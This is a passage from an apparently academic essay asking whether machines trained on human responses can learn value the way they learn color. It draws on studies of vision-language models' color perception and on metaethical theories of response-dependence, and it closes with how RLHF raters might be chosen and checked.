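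Many of the failures have nothing to do with human disagreement, though. Models chose the same blue square most often for "apple", "toad" and "rage". Some models also chose it for nonsense strings, so it seems to be their default when they have no color association for a word. Some human responses also depend on local knowledge. For example, Spanish speakers mostly said that tractors are yellow, because of a popular song.

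### Whose color vision do the models learn?

The basic equation for red refers to people with normal color vision, and the models have learned the responses of those people and hardly anyone else's. In *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) showed six models 25 plates from the Ishihara test, in which colored dots form a number. On some plates, a person with red-green color blindness reads a different number from everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 90.5 percent right when asked to answer as a person with normal vision, but no model exceeded 24 percent when asked to answer as someone with either form of red-green color blindness. The models mostly kept giving the answer a person with normal vision would give, or gave none, even though all six could explain what the test was for and what color blindness is.

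This failure is notable because color scientists can calculate which colors a dichromat will confuse. The models' training data included this information, but the models could not apply it to a picture. A model can learn what most people see without learning how perception depends on the viewer.

Illusions test the other half of the equation, the viewing conditions. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, built 19,000 realistic images, half of them containing an illusion, and used the answers of 241 people to decide which images deceive. In one, an athlete's uniform looks red although the image contains no red pixels. The models they tested were more than 75 percent accurate on ordinary images and much less accurate on illusions. They sometimes made the same mistake as humans and sometimes gave an answer that fitted neither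 the pixels nor human vision. Asking them to judge "based on pixel values" or "based on human perception" made little difference, so they did not distinguish the two questions. But Mao and colleagues then trained a model to answer both, which suggests that models can learn the distinction when the training data mark it.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest comparison with people, covering 32 models and 11 tasks. The models date from early 2025 or before, so today's models may well do better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the tasks.

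| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a color in a picture | 92.0 | 82.9 |
| Comparing colors | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| Counting the colors in a picture | 62.0 | 43.1 |
| Counting objects of a given color | 81.3 | 50.5 |
| Reading a figure made of colored dots | 94.0 | 66.8 |
| Judging colors in an illusion | 63.0 | 50.5 |

The largest gaps are in counting and in picking out a shape, which depend more on number and form than on color. In the last row, ColorBench counts an answer about an illusion as correct if it matches the colors in the image file, so people lose points for seeing the illusion as people normally do. A test of whether a machine has learned a response-dependent concept should instead count an answer as correct if it matches what people see.

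### Sound and taste

Marjieh and colleagues tested how much language models can learn about human perception from text. They gave three GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as two frequencies or two color codes, asked how similar the two stimuli in each pair were, and compared the answers with people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for color, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre.

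The models' pitch ratings reflected more than the distance between frequencies. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, even though many notes lie closer together, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at the octave. The researchers had collected the human ratings for pitch and consonants themselves, so those ratings could not have been in any model's training data. They also shifted the frequencies slightly so that models could not look them up in a table of musical notes, and the correlations remained just as high.

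For color, the researchers varied GPT-4's input. Hexadecimal codes gave the correlation of 0.84, color names 0.79, and images of the colors 0.77. When they replaced each color with words people associated with it, GPT-4 still reached 0.53. So for this task, images gave GPT-4 no advantage over codes or names. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but it improved on the earlier models by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for color. The researchers infer that the improvement came from richer text.

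Models can probably learn more about some senses from text because people have exact notations for the stimuli. A frequency in hertz or a color code specifies the stimulus completely, and people who write about these numbers often describe what they sound or look like. There is no comparable notation for the taste of a pear or the sound of an oboe.

### Smell and humor

Smell is a fairer test of machine learning than color. Cameras are built to imitate human color vision, so images already reflect which differences in light matter to people. A network that predicts odor from chemical structure has to learn which differences between molecules matter. Chemical similarity is a poor guide to smell. For example, the two forms of carvone are mirror images, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

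Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a network on about 5,000 molecules that perfumery databases had labeled with words such as "fruity" or "musty". The network represents each molecule as atoms joined by bonds and repeatedly passes information between neighboring atoms. Fifteen trained panelists then smelled and rated 400 molecules that were new to the network. For just over half of them, the network's odor description was closer to the panel's average than the typical panelist's was. Explicit human labels for a few thousand molecules were therefore enough for the network to predict the average rating about as well as a typical panelist, even though its inputs contained only chemical structure.

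That result also helps interpret claims that a machine is "as good as a person". Each panelist's judgments of smells differ from the average partly because of personal quirks and lapses of attention. A network trained on many people's labels tends not to reproduce those quirks. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding for photographs of 360 rocks. A map built from GPT-4o's similarity ratings predicted people's classifications of the rocks better than a map built from human ratings did. The human map was noisy because most pairs of rocks had received only one or two human ratings.

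Correct answers are much harder to define for humor. In *Do Androids Laugh at "Electric Sheep"?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2023) tested models using *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, in which readers suggest jokes for a cartoon. The best models that worked from the images were about 30 percentage points less accurate than people at picking out the caption written for a given cartoon. GPT-4 could explain the jokes from written descriptions of the cartoons, but judges preferred people's explanations more than two-thirds of the time. Those models are now several generations old, and the gap may have narrowed a great deal.

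Matching a caption to its cartoon tests whether a machine understands the joke, and there is a right answer even if nobody is amused. Whether the joke is funny is response-dependent, so researchers must choose whose amusement counts before they can score a machine on it. Contest editors, voting readers and people who have never seen the magazine would give different answers.

### Does success fall as agreement falls?

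It does, but less simply than the list of senses suggests. Averages of human ratings contain chance variation, so even a perfect predictor would not match them exactly. By a standard result in statistics, its highest expected correlation with them is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Researchers estimate reliability by checking how well one half of the raters predicts the other half. The table applies this to the three cases above for which the studies report both the correlation and the reliability. The last column is a rough calculation from those two figures.

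| Judgment | Model's correlation with people | Reliability of people's ratings | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pitches | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Similarity of consonants | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Colors that go with concepts | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

For pitch, GPT-4 came close to the limit. For consonants, Marjieh and colleagues describe it as on a par with people, and it predicted people's ratings almost as well as other people could. Much of its shortfall from a perfect score came from noise in the ratings, but a better model could still have scored about 0.2 higher. In the third row, human disagreement explains almost none of the shortfall. People's average ratings were very stable, and GPT-4 still missed them, as the CLIP models did with apples.

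Disagreement among people therefore limits how well a machine can do, and the training data determine how close it gets to that limit. Agreement and good training data often occur together, because people write most clearly and most often about things they agree on. But people also agree about some things they seldom put into words, and color-blind people's responses are predictable but rare in the data.

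The second premise of the argument from color is that machines learn color from human responses and their traces. The evidence supports this well for the majority's typical responses, but less well for borderline cases and less common kinds of observer. In those cases, a model is likely to give the majority's answer without indicating that other people would answer differently. This usually does little harm with color, because the majority is large.

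## Which theories make value depend on human responses?

The argument from color works only if value depends on human responses in the same way that color does. Several philosophers have argued that value depends on responses, but they disagree about how. On some theories, a thing is valuable if it would *cause* a certain response in suitable people. On others, it is valuable if it *merits* the response, even if nobody ever has it. Records of what people felt, said or chose show the effects things had on them, so they are much better evidence of value on the first kind of theory than on the second.

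### Mackie's argument from queerness

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective values. If there were any, he thought, they would be "queer", unlike anything else in the world. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, explains this oddity through Mackie's phrase "to-be-pursuedness". An objectively good thing would be something to pursue, so anyone who recognized its goodness would have a reason to want it and, weakness of will aside, would want it. Recognizing an ordinary property, such as a stone's weight, need not make anyone want anything. Mackie concluded that everyday moral claims are in error because they take objective values for granted.

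John McDowell's best-known answer, *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), compares values to colors. We can't say what redness is without mentioning how red things look, yet few people conclude that nothing is really red. McDowell defines color in terms of a thing's "disposition to present a certain sort of perceptual appearance" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A thing keeps that disposition in the dark, so people can be wrong about its color in a way they can't be wrong about being in pain. McDowell proposed that values, like colors, can't be understood apart from human sensibility, but that we can still be ignorant of them or mistaken about them. On this view, a link between value and what moves people is no stranger than the link between redness and how things look.

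According to McCauley (2007), American moral realists of the time mostly tried to reduce moral properties to natural ones or build them out of natural ones. British realists were more impressed by G. E. Moore's arguments against doing so, and looked for another way to defend the reality of moral properties. McDowell's comparison with color offered one way to do this.

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, objects that McDowell's reply to Mackie can be read in two ways, depending on whether "we" means people as they actually are or as they might have been. One reading vindicates realism about values but fails to answer Mackie, and the other answers Mackie but puts the realism at risk. McDowell answers that Mackie's target was only the idea that anyone who *recognizes* a value is moved by it, and that nobody has to defend the "crazy idea" that people who are blind to a value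 are moved by it too. If human beings had never been able to distinguish wavelengths of light, they would not have responded to colors, but that possibility does not make anyone doubt that tomatoes are red.

### Fear and danger

McDowell never thought the comparison with color was exact. As he put it in 2006, values are linked with responses that are "not merely elicited but merited".

A dangerous thing is more plausibly one that merits fear than one that would frighten people. Many people fear harmless house spiders, but carbon monoxide, which can kill, frightens hardly anyone who walks into a room full of it, because it has no color or smell. If "dangerous" meant "would frighten people", the spiders could count as dangerous and the gas as safe.

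Someone who prefers a cause theory can deal with the gas by improving the conditions, since people who knew what it does would be afraid of it. Spiders are harder, because many people who fear them know they are harmless. Discounting those people as a minority doesn't solve the problem, because we would still call the fear misplaced if most people had it, and "misplaced" is a judgment about merit.

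Philosophers call theories that explain value by merited responses "fitting attitude" theories. Everyone agrees that it is fitting to approve of good things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, these theories are distinctive because they attempt to explain goodness by the fittingness of the approval. Whether the approval explains the goodness or the goodness explains the approval is the Euthyphro contrast again, applied to merited responses instead of actual ones. The fitting attitude explanation works only if people can have the attitude without first believing that the thing is good. If fear partly consisted in believing that something is dangerous, danger would explain when fear is fitting, rather than the fittingness of fear explaining danger.

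Danger is an unusually easy case because judgments about it can be checked against injuries and deaths, which do not depend on anyone's fear. There is no similar check on whether an insult merited anger.

Humor has no such check, and McDowell (1988) uses it in *Projection and Truth in Ethics* to raise a problem about which response to look for. People laugh out of embarrassment as well as amusement, so making people laugh isn't enough to make something funny. The right response seems to be amusement, but McDowell suggests, much as Wright does, that amusement may already involve the idea of the funny. If so, a recording of laughter doesn't by itself capture the relevant response, and whoever labels the recordings must already know what it is to find something funny.

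McDowell argued against Simon Blackburn, who held that people project their own attitudes onto a world that contains no values. Blackburn said that on a realist view the moral features of things are the parents of our feelings, while on his own view they are the children. McDowell suggested that the features and the feelings might be siblings, with neither coming first.

Blackburn agreed that some sensibilities are better than others and that people can argue about which. He and McDowell disagree about where the standards for ranking them come from. McDowell thinks that explaining what makes one sense of humor more discriminating than another requires an understanding of what is really funny, so someone with no sense of humor could not work out the ranking.

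A merit theory also needs a distinction between giving people reasons and manipulating them. McDowell considers Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that modern moral language can no longer make this distinction. If MacIntyre were right, McDowell says, ethics could not contain truth in any serious sense, because changing someone's mind would just mean having power over them. A learner would have to examine what was said in a conversation and judge whether it was a good reason, because a record of people's opinions before and after would not show whether they had been given reasons or manipulated.

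### Lewis on wanting to want

David Lewis's theory, in the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues, is the clearest example of a cause theory. Lewis says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks what valuing is, what sorts of things people can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what status this equation has. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, sets out several of Lewis's answers.

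Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires smoking but does not value it. Someone who is bored by opera but wants to love it values opera without yet desiring it.

Since valuing is a kind of desiring, people can value whatever they can desire. Lewis thought that every desire could be understood as a desire to have some property oneself, such as being courageous or living in a world that contains little pain. People can therefore share a value but have different aims. If you and I both value being a good friend, each of us aims to be a good friend to our own friends.

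The ideal conditions are conditions of imaginative acquaintance. To find out whether a life of solitude is a value, a person has to imagine vividly what living it would be like and see whether they then desire to desire it.

In Lewis's theory, "we" covers everyone who shares the speaker's relevant dispositions, which may be only the speaker. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories of this kind. If a value is whatever tends to produce a certain response in us, it is unclear what to say when people respond differently. Lewis can narrow the group to people whose responses agree, but then two people who seem to be arguing about whether solitude is good may each be talking about a different "we", and both could be right.

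Lewis takes the equation to be true by the definition of "value". He holds that people can still be wrong about values, because they can be wrong about what they would want to want. He also denies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that the theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this.

The theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, so researchers could in principle study values by experiment. But participants would have to imagine each thing fully, perhaps for hours, and then report their desires about their own desires.

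Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that Lewis has captured the ordinary concept of value. Lewis claimed that people who investigate values never consider whether values might differ from what we are disposed to value, because no such possibility exists. Svavarsdóttir's counterexample is a person who cares a great deal about very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that they are of great value. Lewis also demanded a detailed story of how something specific could be a value that we are not disposed to value, or the reverse, and Svavarsdóttir thinks theology can supply one. She concludes that Lewis's theory fails as an analysis of the concept people have but might be worth adopting as a reform.

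She also discusses what she calls the "So what?" objection. People ask whether something is valuable in order to scrutinize their own commitments, and it isn't obvious why a fact about their dispositions should settle the matter. She suggests in reply that people may ask in order to go through the thought and feeling involved in answering. An oracle who announced the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when you are on the first page of a thriller. A machine that perfectly predicted what people would value would be such an oracle, because its answers would be correct but would not take people through that thought and feeling.

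### Smith and Johnston on reason

A theory of value does not by itself determine which actions are right. Nolan points out that Lewis rejected the view that people should always produce as much good as possible, and that he disapproved of stealing and betrayal even to help distant people in great need. If values are what we would want to want, it is unclear why a person should obey a rule that hinders promoting them. Nolan tentatively answers that Lewis accepted values relative to each person, such as not being a traitor oneself.

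Michael Smith's symposium paper deals directly with rightness. It begins from three claims that each look plausible: moral judgments express beliefs, a person who judges an action right is normally motivated to do it, and motivation requires desire. Together they imply that believing an action is right necessarily brings a desire with it. This is puzzling because people's beliefs about the world usually leave open what they want.

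Smith and colleagues report Smith's preferred solution, on which an action is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to valid principles of reason. Some of these principles correspond to moral ones. One might be that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, at least when nothing counts against it. To believe that an action is right is then to believe that you would desire to do it if you reasoned well. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do it is to that extent irrational.

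Smith supports the appeal to reason with Philippa Foot's example of the people who defended Leningrad during the German siege. They loved their city because they had grown up in it. If they had grown up in Berlin, they would have loved Berlin instead, and nobody would have been making a mistake. Smith argues that someone who fights for justice, by contrast, thinks that it deserves devotion and that a person who cares nothing for it is making a mistake. If caring about justice were like loving Leningrad, disapproving of an unjust person would be as absurd as disapproving of a Berliner for loving Berlin. Smith thinks taste in painting is more like love of Leningrad, since people who disagree about Turner and Pollock can usually accept the disagreement.

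Smith's equation describes what someone *would* desire, as a cause theory does, but its conditions include reasoning by valid principles. To tell who meets them, you have to know which principles are valid, and that is a question about merit. Lewis resisted adding such a condition. He thought that calling the disposition to value genuine values "rational" would only be juggling terms.

The subjects in Smith's equation also include all rational creatures, not just humans, and he has in mind the desires they would all have if they reasoned this way. A machine that reasoned well enough could therefore be one of the subjects, and might find out what is right without consulting anyone. But Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of the kind he needs, in which case every claim that an action is right would be false unless we revised the concept. He also thinks Lewis was right not to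 rest the case for a dispositional theory on a close analogy between values and secondary qualities. A defender of the argument from color can't simply use either theory to support the argument's third premise.

Mark Johnston, the third contributor, also includes reason in his account. Roughly, he holds that something is a value if reason is on the side of valuing it. An obvious worry is that reasons eventually run out, leaving only the way people happen to be. Smith, who refers to Johnston on this point, replies that people's disposition to say "12" when asked for 7 + 5 also rests in the end on something they take for granted, and that this does not make sums arbitrary. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but people who think carefully about how to weigh justice against self-interest often disagree, which rarely happens when people add carefully.

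In later work, Johnston also stresses feeling. He argues that someone who has never been moved by the particular ways in which things are charming, banal or sublime is ignorant of those values, though someone who knows them may judge a given case coolly.

### Pettit and Jackson on what words pick out

Philip Pettit and Frank Jackson hold that responses determine only which property a word picks out, as in Pettit's account of "red". They extend this view to a whole language community in a joint 2002 paper, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On their account, a word is response-dependent if people can know, just by understanding it, that it picks out a property of the things that would seem to have that property under favorable, independently specified conditions.

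Suppose that people of all sorts judge thousands of ways of dividing a cake, and that in all the divisions that strike them as fair, nobody would prefer another person's slice. On a view of this kind, "fair" might then refer to exactly that property when applied to dividing a cake. A machine that discovered the property could assess divisions among a million people, which no human could take in, and could overrule a human judge who had miscounted the slices.

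There might also be no such property. Jackson and Pettit allow that observers may fail to converge on one even under favorable conditions, in which case the word would not refer to any property. The word "red" probably does refer to one, because people with normal vision agree about typical reds. It is much less certain that the things people call cruel or unjust share anything a machine could detect without using moral concepts.

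### What a learner would need

The table fills in the basic equation for each theory and adds the data that a learner would have to collect.

| Theory | Whose responses | Which response | Conditions | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The speaker and everyone with the same dispositions | Desiring to desire | Full and vivid imagining | What people want to want after imagining the thing |
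| Pettit and Jackson | Speakers of the language | The word's seeming to apply | Favorable, and specified independently | Enough clear cases to identify a shared property |
| McDowell | People able to recognize the value | Fear, amusement, admiration and so on | The thing merits the response | Responses, plus the reasons for and against them |
| Smith, for rightness | Rational creatures | Desiring to do the action | Deliberation by valid principles | The valid principles |
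| Johnston | People open to reasons | Valuing | Reason favors it | The reasons for and against valuing the thing |

Lewis's theory and Pettit and Jackson's theory both call for observations of people's responses. Some would be expensive to make, but they are of the same general kind as the color matches that Wright and Guild collected. If Lewis's theory is right, a complete record of what people would desire under his conditions would include everything there is to know about value.

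The other theories need more than a record of people's responses. A file listing everything anyone has ever feared, and exactly when and where, would show what causes fear but not which fears were warranted. Researchers could add a column in which people mark each fear as warranted or not, but those marks are also human responses and can be mistaken. The researchers could keep only the marks made by good judges, but they would need a way to tell who the good judges are, and Wright doubts that anyone can describe such a judge without using moral terms. Each addition to the file leaves open whether the new entries are correct.

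A machine may still be able to learn what merits fear. Children also begin with other people's reactions. They see adults recoil from some things, laugh at others and argue about both, and eventually they can criticize the adults. Written records contain many arguments about why a fear is silly or an insult serious, and a learner could pick up from them which considerations count. But on the merit theories, agreement with the record can't be the final test. A machine that disagreed with nearly everyone about whether some practice was cruel might have misunderstood cruelty, or it might have noticed something they had missed. McDowell makes a similar point about people when he says that a good theory must treat our view of which things are valuable as "a work in progress".

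Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, summarizes McDowell's position as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit *merited* responses in *appropriate* agents. Color science can replace both adjectives with lighting standards and vision tests. If nobody can find replacements for them in the moral case, the two equations are similar mostly in form.

### Is seeing emotion a better model?

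Some defenders of moral perception might do better to use emotion rather than color as their model. People say that they can see the rudeness of a gesture or that what some children are doing to a cat is wrong. De Mesel (2016), in *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, argues that this is more like seeing that someone is sad than like seeing that a tile is red. Seeing sadness has the features that made color an attractive model. It involves a human response, people can get it wrong, and they often do it without inferring anything from evidence. It also resembles moral perception in ways that seeing color does not.

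One difference between color and value is that people can try to see an act's value differently. It makes no sense to tell someone in good light to try to see a white table as black. But someone who is told "look again, those are tears of joy" can try to see the tears that way, and may succeed or fail. People can likewise urge each other to see an act as cowardly rather than cautious.

Upbringing and concepts also matter more for judging value than for seeing color. Children soon learn to tell colors apart, and nobody expects them to keep working on it for life. People who become very good at reading others or judging conduct seem wiser and more mature for it, while someone with a fine eye for shades of green does not. De Mesel borrows a comparison with a mechanic whose training lets them hear an engine fault that was there anyway.

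Blindness to values also differs from color blindness. Color-blind people usually know that they can't distinguish certain colors, and will say so, but a person who fails to see that a colleague is miserable, or that a joke was cruel, normally denies it. Blackburn observed that a really coarse man thinks he is in order and others are too fastidious. People also perceive color only by sight, whereas they can hear sadness as well as see it, and can learn of an injustice without seeing anything.

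De Mesel's comparison is better as an account of how people come to recognize value. It also points to a problem in collecting data. Researchers can use a quick test to exclude unsuitable observers of color, but the people who are worst at recognizing emotion and value may be the most confident, so researchers can't identify them from their own reports.

De Mesel's comparison with seeing emotion, though, counts against the argument from color, because a sad person is sad whatever onlookers think. In Wright's terms, onlookers' judgments track the sadness rather than determine it. De Mesel compares only *seeing* emotion with *seeing* value, and does not claim that values are like emotions in other respects. But someone who extended the comparison to values themselves would conclude that moral judgments are evidence of something beyond those judgments. If a machine learned to read faces from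 onlookers' labels, its developers could discover the onlookers' shared mistakes by asking the people in the pictures how they felt, but there is no obvious equivalent check for value judgments.

### What alignment researchers assume

Researchers who train reward models need not hold any theory of value, and many of them would probably say that they are only collecting useful feedback. But suppose that a developer treats a reward model's score as a measure of how good an output is, and checks the model only against further human choices. The developer is then relying on something like this equation:

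*Output A is better than output B if and only if these raters would choose A over B in this rating task.*

This is a much cruder cause theory than Lewis's. The subjects are whoever took the job. The response is a choice, which may express a craving the rater would rather not have. The conditions include the instructions, the pay and the time available. None of the philosophers in the table would accept such an equation as an account of value.

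A developer can instead treat the choices as fallible evidence. That is more sensible, but it requires some other standard for identifying raters' mistakes. If developers compare quick ratings with those of people who had more time and better information, the slower ratings become the standard, and the approach moves toward Lewis's. Color scientists did much the same when they judged the 1931 curves against better matches. If developers ask raters for reasons and have other people criticize those reasons, they collect material that a merit theory would need, though someone still has to decide which criticisms are good.

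Some writers on alignment make these choices explicit. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* distinguishes between aligning an AI system with people's revealed preferences, their ideal preferences, their interests, or values. Revealed preferences are the ones people show through their choices, as raters do. Ideal preferences are closer to what Lewis had in mind. Sotala argues that preference is an inadequate definition of human values, and proposes that values are emotionally colored mental representations that encode how rewarding the brain expects things to be. A machine could learn everything about these representations without learning whether the things people find rewarding merit that response.

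The assumption also appears in test scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues asked language models for moral verdicts and scored them against human verdicts. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can predict basic moral judgments, but a model would lose a point if it rejected a human verdict for a good reason that the human judges had missed.

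## Can a good judge of value be described without moral terms?

Color researchers can decide whose answers count before they know the color of any sample. Crispin Wright argues that nobody can do this for morals, because deciding who is fit to judge a moral question itself requires a moral judgment. If he is right, the phrase "suitable people" in a basic equation for value relies on the facts that the equation was supposed to explain. Developers have the same difficulty when they choose people to label examples of cruelty.

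### The chameleon and the provisional equation

Wright's argument begins with his repair to the basic equation. The equation fails for a red chameleon in a dark room, because the light S needs to see it well would turn it green. The equation also fails for "green", because S would judge the chameleon green if the light were on, so the equation counts it as green in the dark while its skin is still red. Mark Johnston called this problem "altering", because creating the conditions for a good judgment can change what S is supposed to judge.

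Wright moves the conditions to the front and calls the result a provisional equation:

*If conditions C hold, then (x is red if and only if S judges that x is red).*

While the room is dark, C does not hold, and the equation implies nothing about the chameleon's color. Once the light is on, the chameleon is green and S judges that it is green, as the equation requires. (Questions can have a similar effect on people, who may have no opinion about a remark until someone asks for one.)

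### Why red passes

A provisional equation can be true whether S's judgments determine what is red or only track it, so its truth does not settle the Euthyphro contrast. Wright sets four conditions for concluding that the judgments determine what is red, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains each.

The a priority condition requires that anyone who has the concept be able to know the equation just by thinking about it. People who understand "red" know that a thing in plain view and good light is red if and only if a normal, attentive person judges that it is. They have to look at a tile to find out its color, but they don't need an experiment to establish the equation.

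The substantiality condition rules out describing C as whatever it takes to get the answer right, because that description would make even an equation for "square" true by construction. Yates tests an equation by replacing that description with something more specific, such as good light, a plain view and statistically normal people. The equation for "square" may still be true, but we could learn that only from experience, whereas we can still know that the equation for red is true just by thinking about it. Wright asks for normal conditions rather than ideal ones because "ideal for judging color" would just mean "whatever helps people judge color correctly".

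The independence condition requires that C not presuppose any facts about the thing's color. C would violate this if it required the tile's color to stay the same while S looked, because the tile would then need to have a color before S judged it. Wright's actual conditions concern daylight, distance, eyesight and attention, all of which an experimenter can check without knowing the tile's color. S must also have the concept of red, but a person can have it without knowing the color of any particular object.

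Finally, the extremal condition requires that the equation meet the other three only because the judgments determine the facts. Pain shows why Wright needs this condition. People who understand what pain is are in pain if and only if they judge that they are, and this equation meets the other three conditions. But it does so because people feel their pains directly and can't miss them, not because judging that they are in pain puts them in pain.

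Wright finds no rival explanation of this kind for red, and concludes that the best judgments determine which things are red. This is the most disputable step, because "red" might name a physical property, as Philip Pettit's theory allows. People could then know the equation just by understanding the word, even though their judgments only tracked the property and did not determine which things have it.

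### Why shape fails

Wright's example for shape is an object that looks pear-shaped. One good look is usually enough for color, but a square table can look like a trapezoid from where you are sitting. S therefore has to view the object from several positions, and C has to require that its shape stay the same throughout. This requirement presupposes that the object already has a shape, which violates the independence condition.

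Wright suggests that several people could get around this by looking from different positions at the same moment and counting the majority view as the best judgment. The equation still fails the a priori condition, because measurements can overrule how a thing looks, and people know only from experience that the two usually agree. Judgments of shape therefore track something that does not depend on them.

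### A culpably insensitive remark

Wright's moral example is the judgment that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. S must examine Jones's motives, the remark's consequences, and the consequences Jones could have foreseen. S must make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, take into account every morally relevant consideration, pay full attention, and have no doubt about having done all this.

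Someone could do nearly all of this and still be a bad judge. Suppose Jones joked about a colleague's dead son. A callous person might understand how much the joke hurt, and that Jones knew it would, yet see nothing wrong with it. So Wright also requires S to be morally suitable, which means S "accepts the right moral principles, or has the right moral intuitions or sentiments".

This addition violates the independence condition, because nobody can tell whether S's principles are right without already knowing a good deal about which remarks are culpable. It also violates the substantiality condition, since a person with the right principles, all the facts and no lapses of attention could hardly get the answer wrong. Requiring every "morally relevant" consideration raises a milder form of the same problem, because people who disagree about the remark may also disagree about whether it matters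 that Jones was the colleague's boss.

Requiring judges to be morally suitable keeps C from being independent, so a defender of the comparison with color might require only that they be statistically normal. That would make C independent, but the equation would then fail the a priority condition. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, says that slavery always merited outrage, even if there was a time when most people could not feel any. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" can see that this is possible, and so can't know just by reflection that normal, attentive people judge correctly.

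Wright found a way around a similar obstacle for intentions. People's judgments about their own intentions count only if they are not deceiving themselves, but "not deceiving themselves" may just mean "not in any state that would make them wrong". Wright removes the condition and presumes that people are free of self-deception unless there is evidence against it, such as a conflict between what they say they intend and what they do. This approach is harder to apply to moral suitability, because the main evidence that someone is unsuitable would be their moral mistakes, and we would need to know the right answers to recognize those.

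Wright concludes that whether a moral judgment has the proper pedigree "is, irreducibly, a moral question", so moral qualities are not secondary qualities. He does not think they are primary qualities like shape either. Primary qualities are connected to one another, as motion is to position, and they affect perceivers in ways that help explain why our judgments of shape are so accurate. Wright sees nothing comparable for moral qualities, and says we have "no inkling" of how such an explanation would go. Moral realists who think injustice helps cause revolts would disagree. Wright advises looking for an account of morals outside the distinction between primary and secondary qualities.

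### Is the circle harmless?

Some philosophers accept the circularity but deny that it is a problem. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, reports Simon Blackburn's objection that Michael Smith's account of rightness makes no progress, because deciding which conditions are the right ones requires moral judgment. Smith answered that the equation for color is no more reductive, yet Blackburn seems to accept that people can learn something from it.

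Jaffro separates two kinds of repetition, using the example of humor. It is harmless to say that a thing is funny if and only if people in the appropriate conditions find it funny, since this only makes explicit that whether something is funny depends on our responses. But if the theory lists a sense of the comic among those conditions, it assumes what it was meant to explain. Wright's conditions for red require S to have the concept of red, but they presuppose nothing about which things are red. The moral equation has the second, more damaging kind of repetition.

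Jaffro also rejects the parallel with color because arguments can change moral responses but can't change how a color looks. If you take a shirt outside to see its real color and it is red, but you still say it is green, either your eyes are faulty or you are pretending. But if you judge an action desirable in the best available conditions, someone may still give you a good reason to reconsider. Jaffro therefore thinks argument is part of the process of responding morally, whereas good light is only a background condition for seeing color.

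McDowell never promised to describe good judges in non-moral terms, so he can accept the circularity. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to collect value judgments the way W. D. Wright collected color matches.

### Hiring judges of cruelty

A color laboratory can screen applicants for color blindness with a book of dotted plates. What test could a developer use to screen applicants who want to rate cruelty or fairness?

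Some tests require no moral view. A developer can check whether applicants read carefully, know the relevant facts and give the same answer a week later. The developer can also check the factual parts of their judgments. A rater of cruelty should notice that the victim was in pain and that the person causing the pain knew it, and a rater of fairness should count the shares correctly. These tests would catch many mistakes, but a callous person could pass them all. They also don't help when raters agree on the facts but disagree about whether the pain was justified, or whether the person who worked hardest should get more.

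Testing applicants' feelings would be worse. Koons argues that no single emotion goes with wrongdoing, and gives the example of a Tibetan monk who survived the killing of almost everyone in his monastery. The monk expressed sadness about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger, disgust or bitterness, and Koons thinks none of them would be making a mistake. Anger can also be an appropriate response to incompetence, which need not be immoral. The monk would therefore have failed a test for outrage, and passing it would not have shown that someone could tell cruelty from incompetence.

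The developer could instead test raters on easy cases and reject anyone who thinks it is fine to burn a cat for fun. This is sensible, but the test's answer key is a list of moral verdicts. Relying on those verdicts does little harm when nearly everyone agrees on them. However, the test gives little help with disputed cases, where the choice of raters matters most.

### Three jobs for a rater

In practice, developers have to hire raters, or "annotators", for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles these raters can play. They can extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decisions give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

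The table shows what each role implies for hiring and checking raters. The last column adds Wright's question and shows where someone still has to make a moral judgment when raters assess something like cruelty.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check their work | Where a moral judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' own labels | Whether the designers are good judges |
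| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | See whether raters agree | Who counts as an expert on cruelty |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't penalize disagreement | Whether the community's view is the one to follow |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't penalize disagreement | Whether such a sample has the right to decide |

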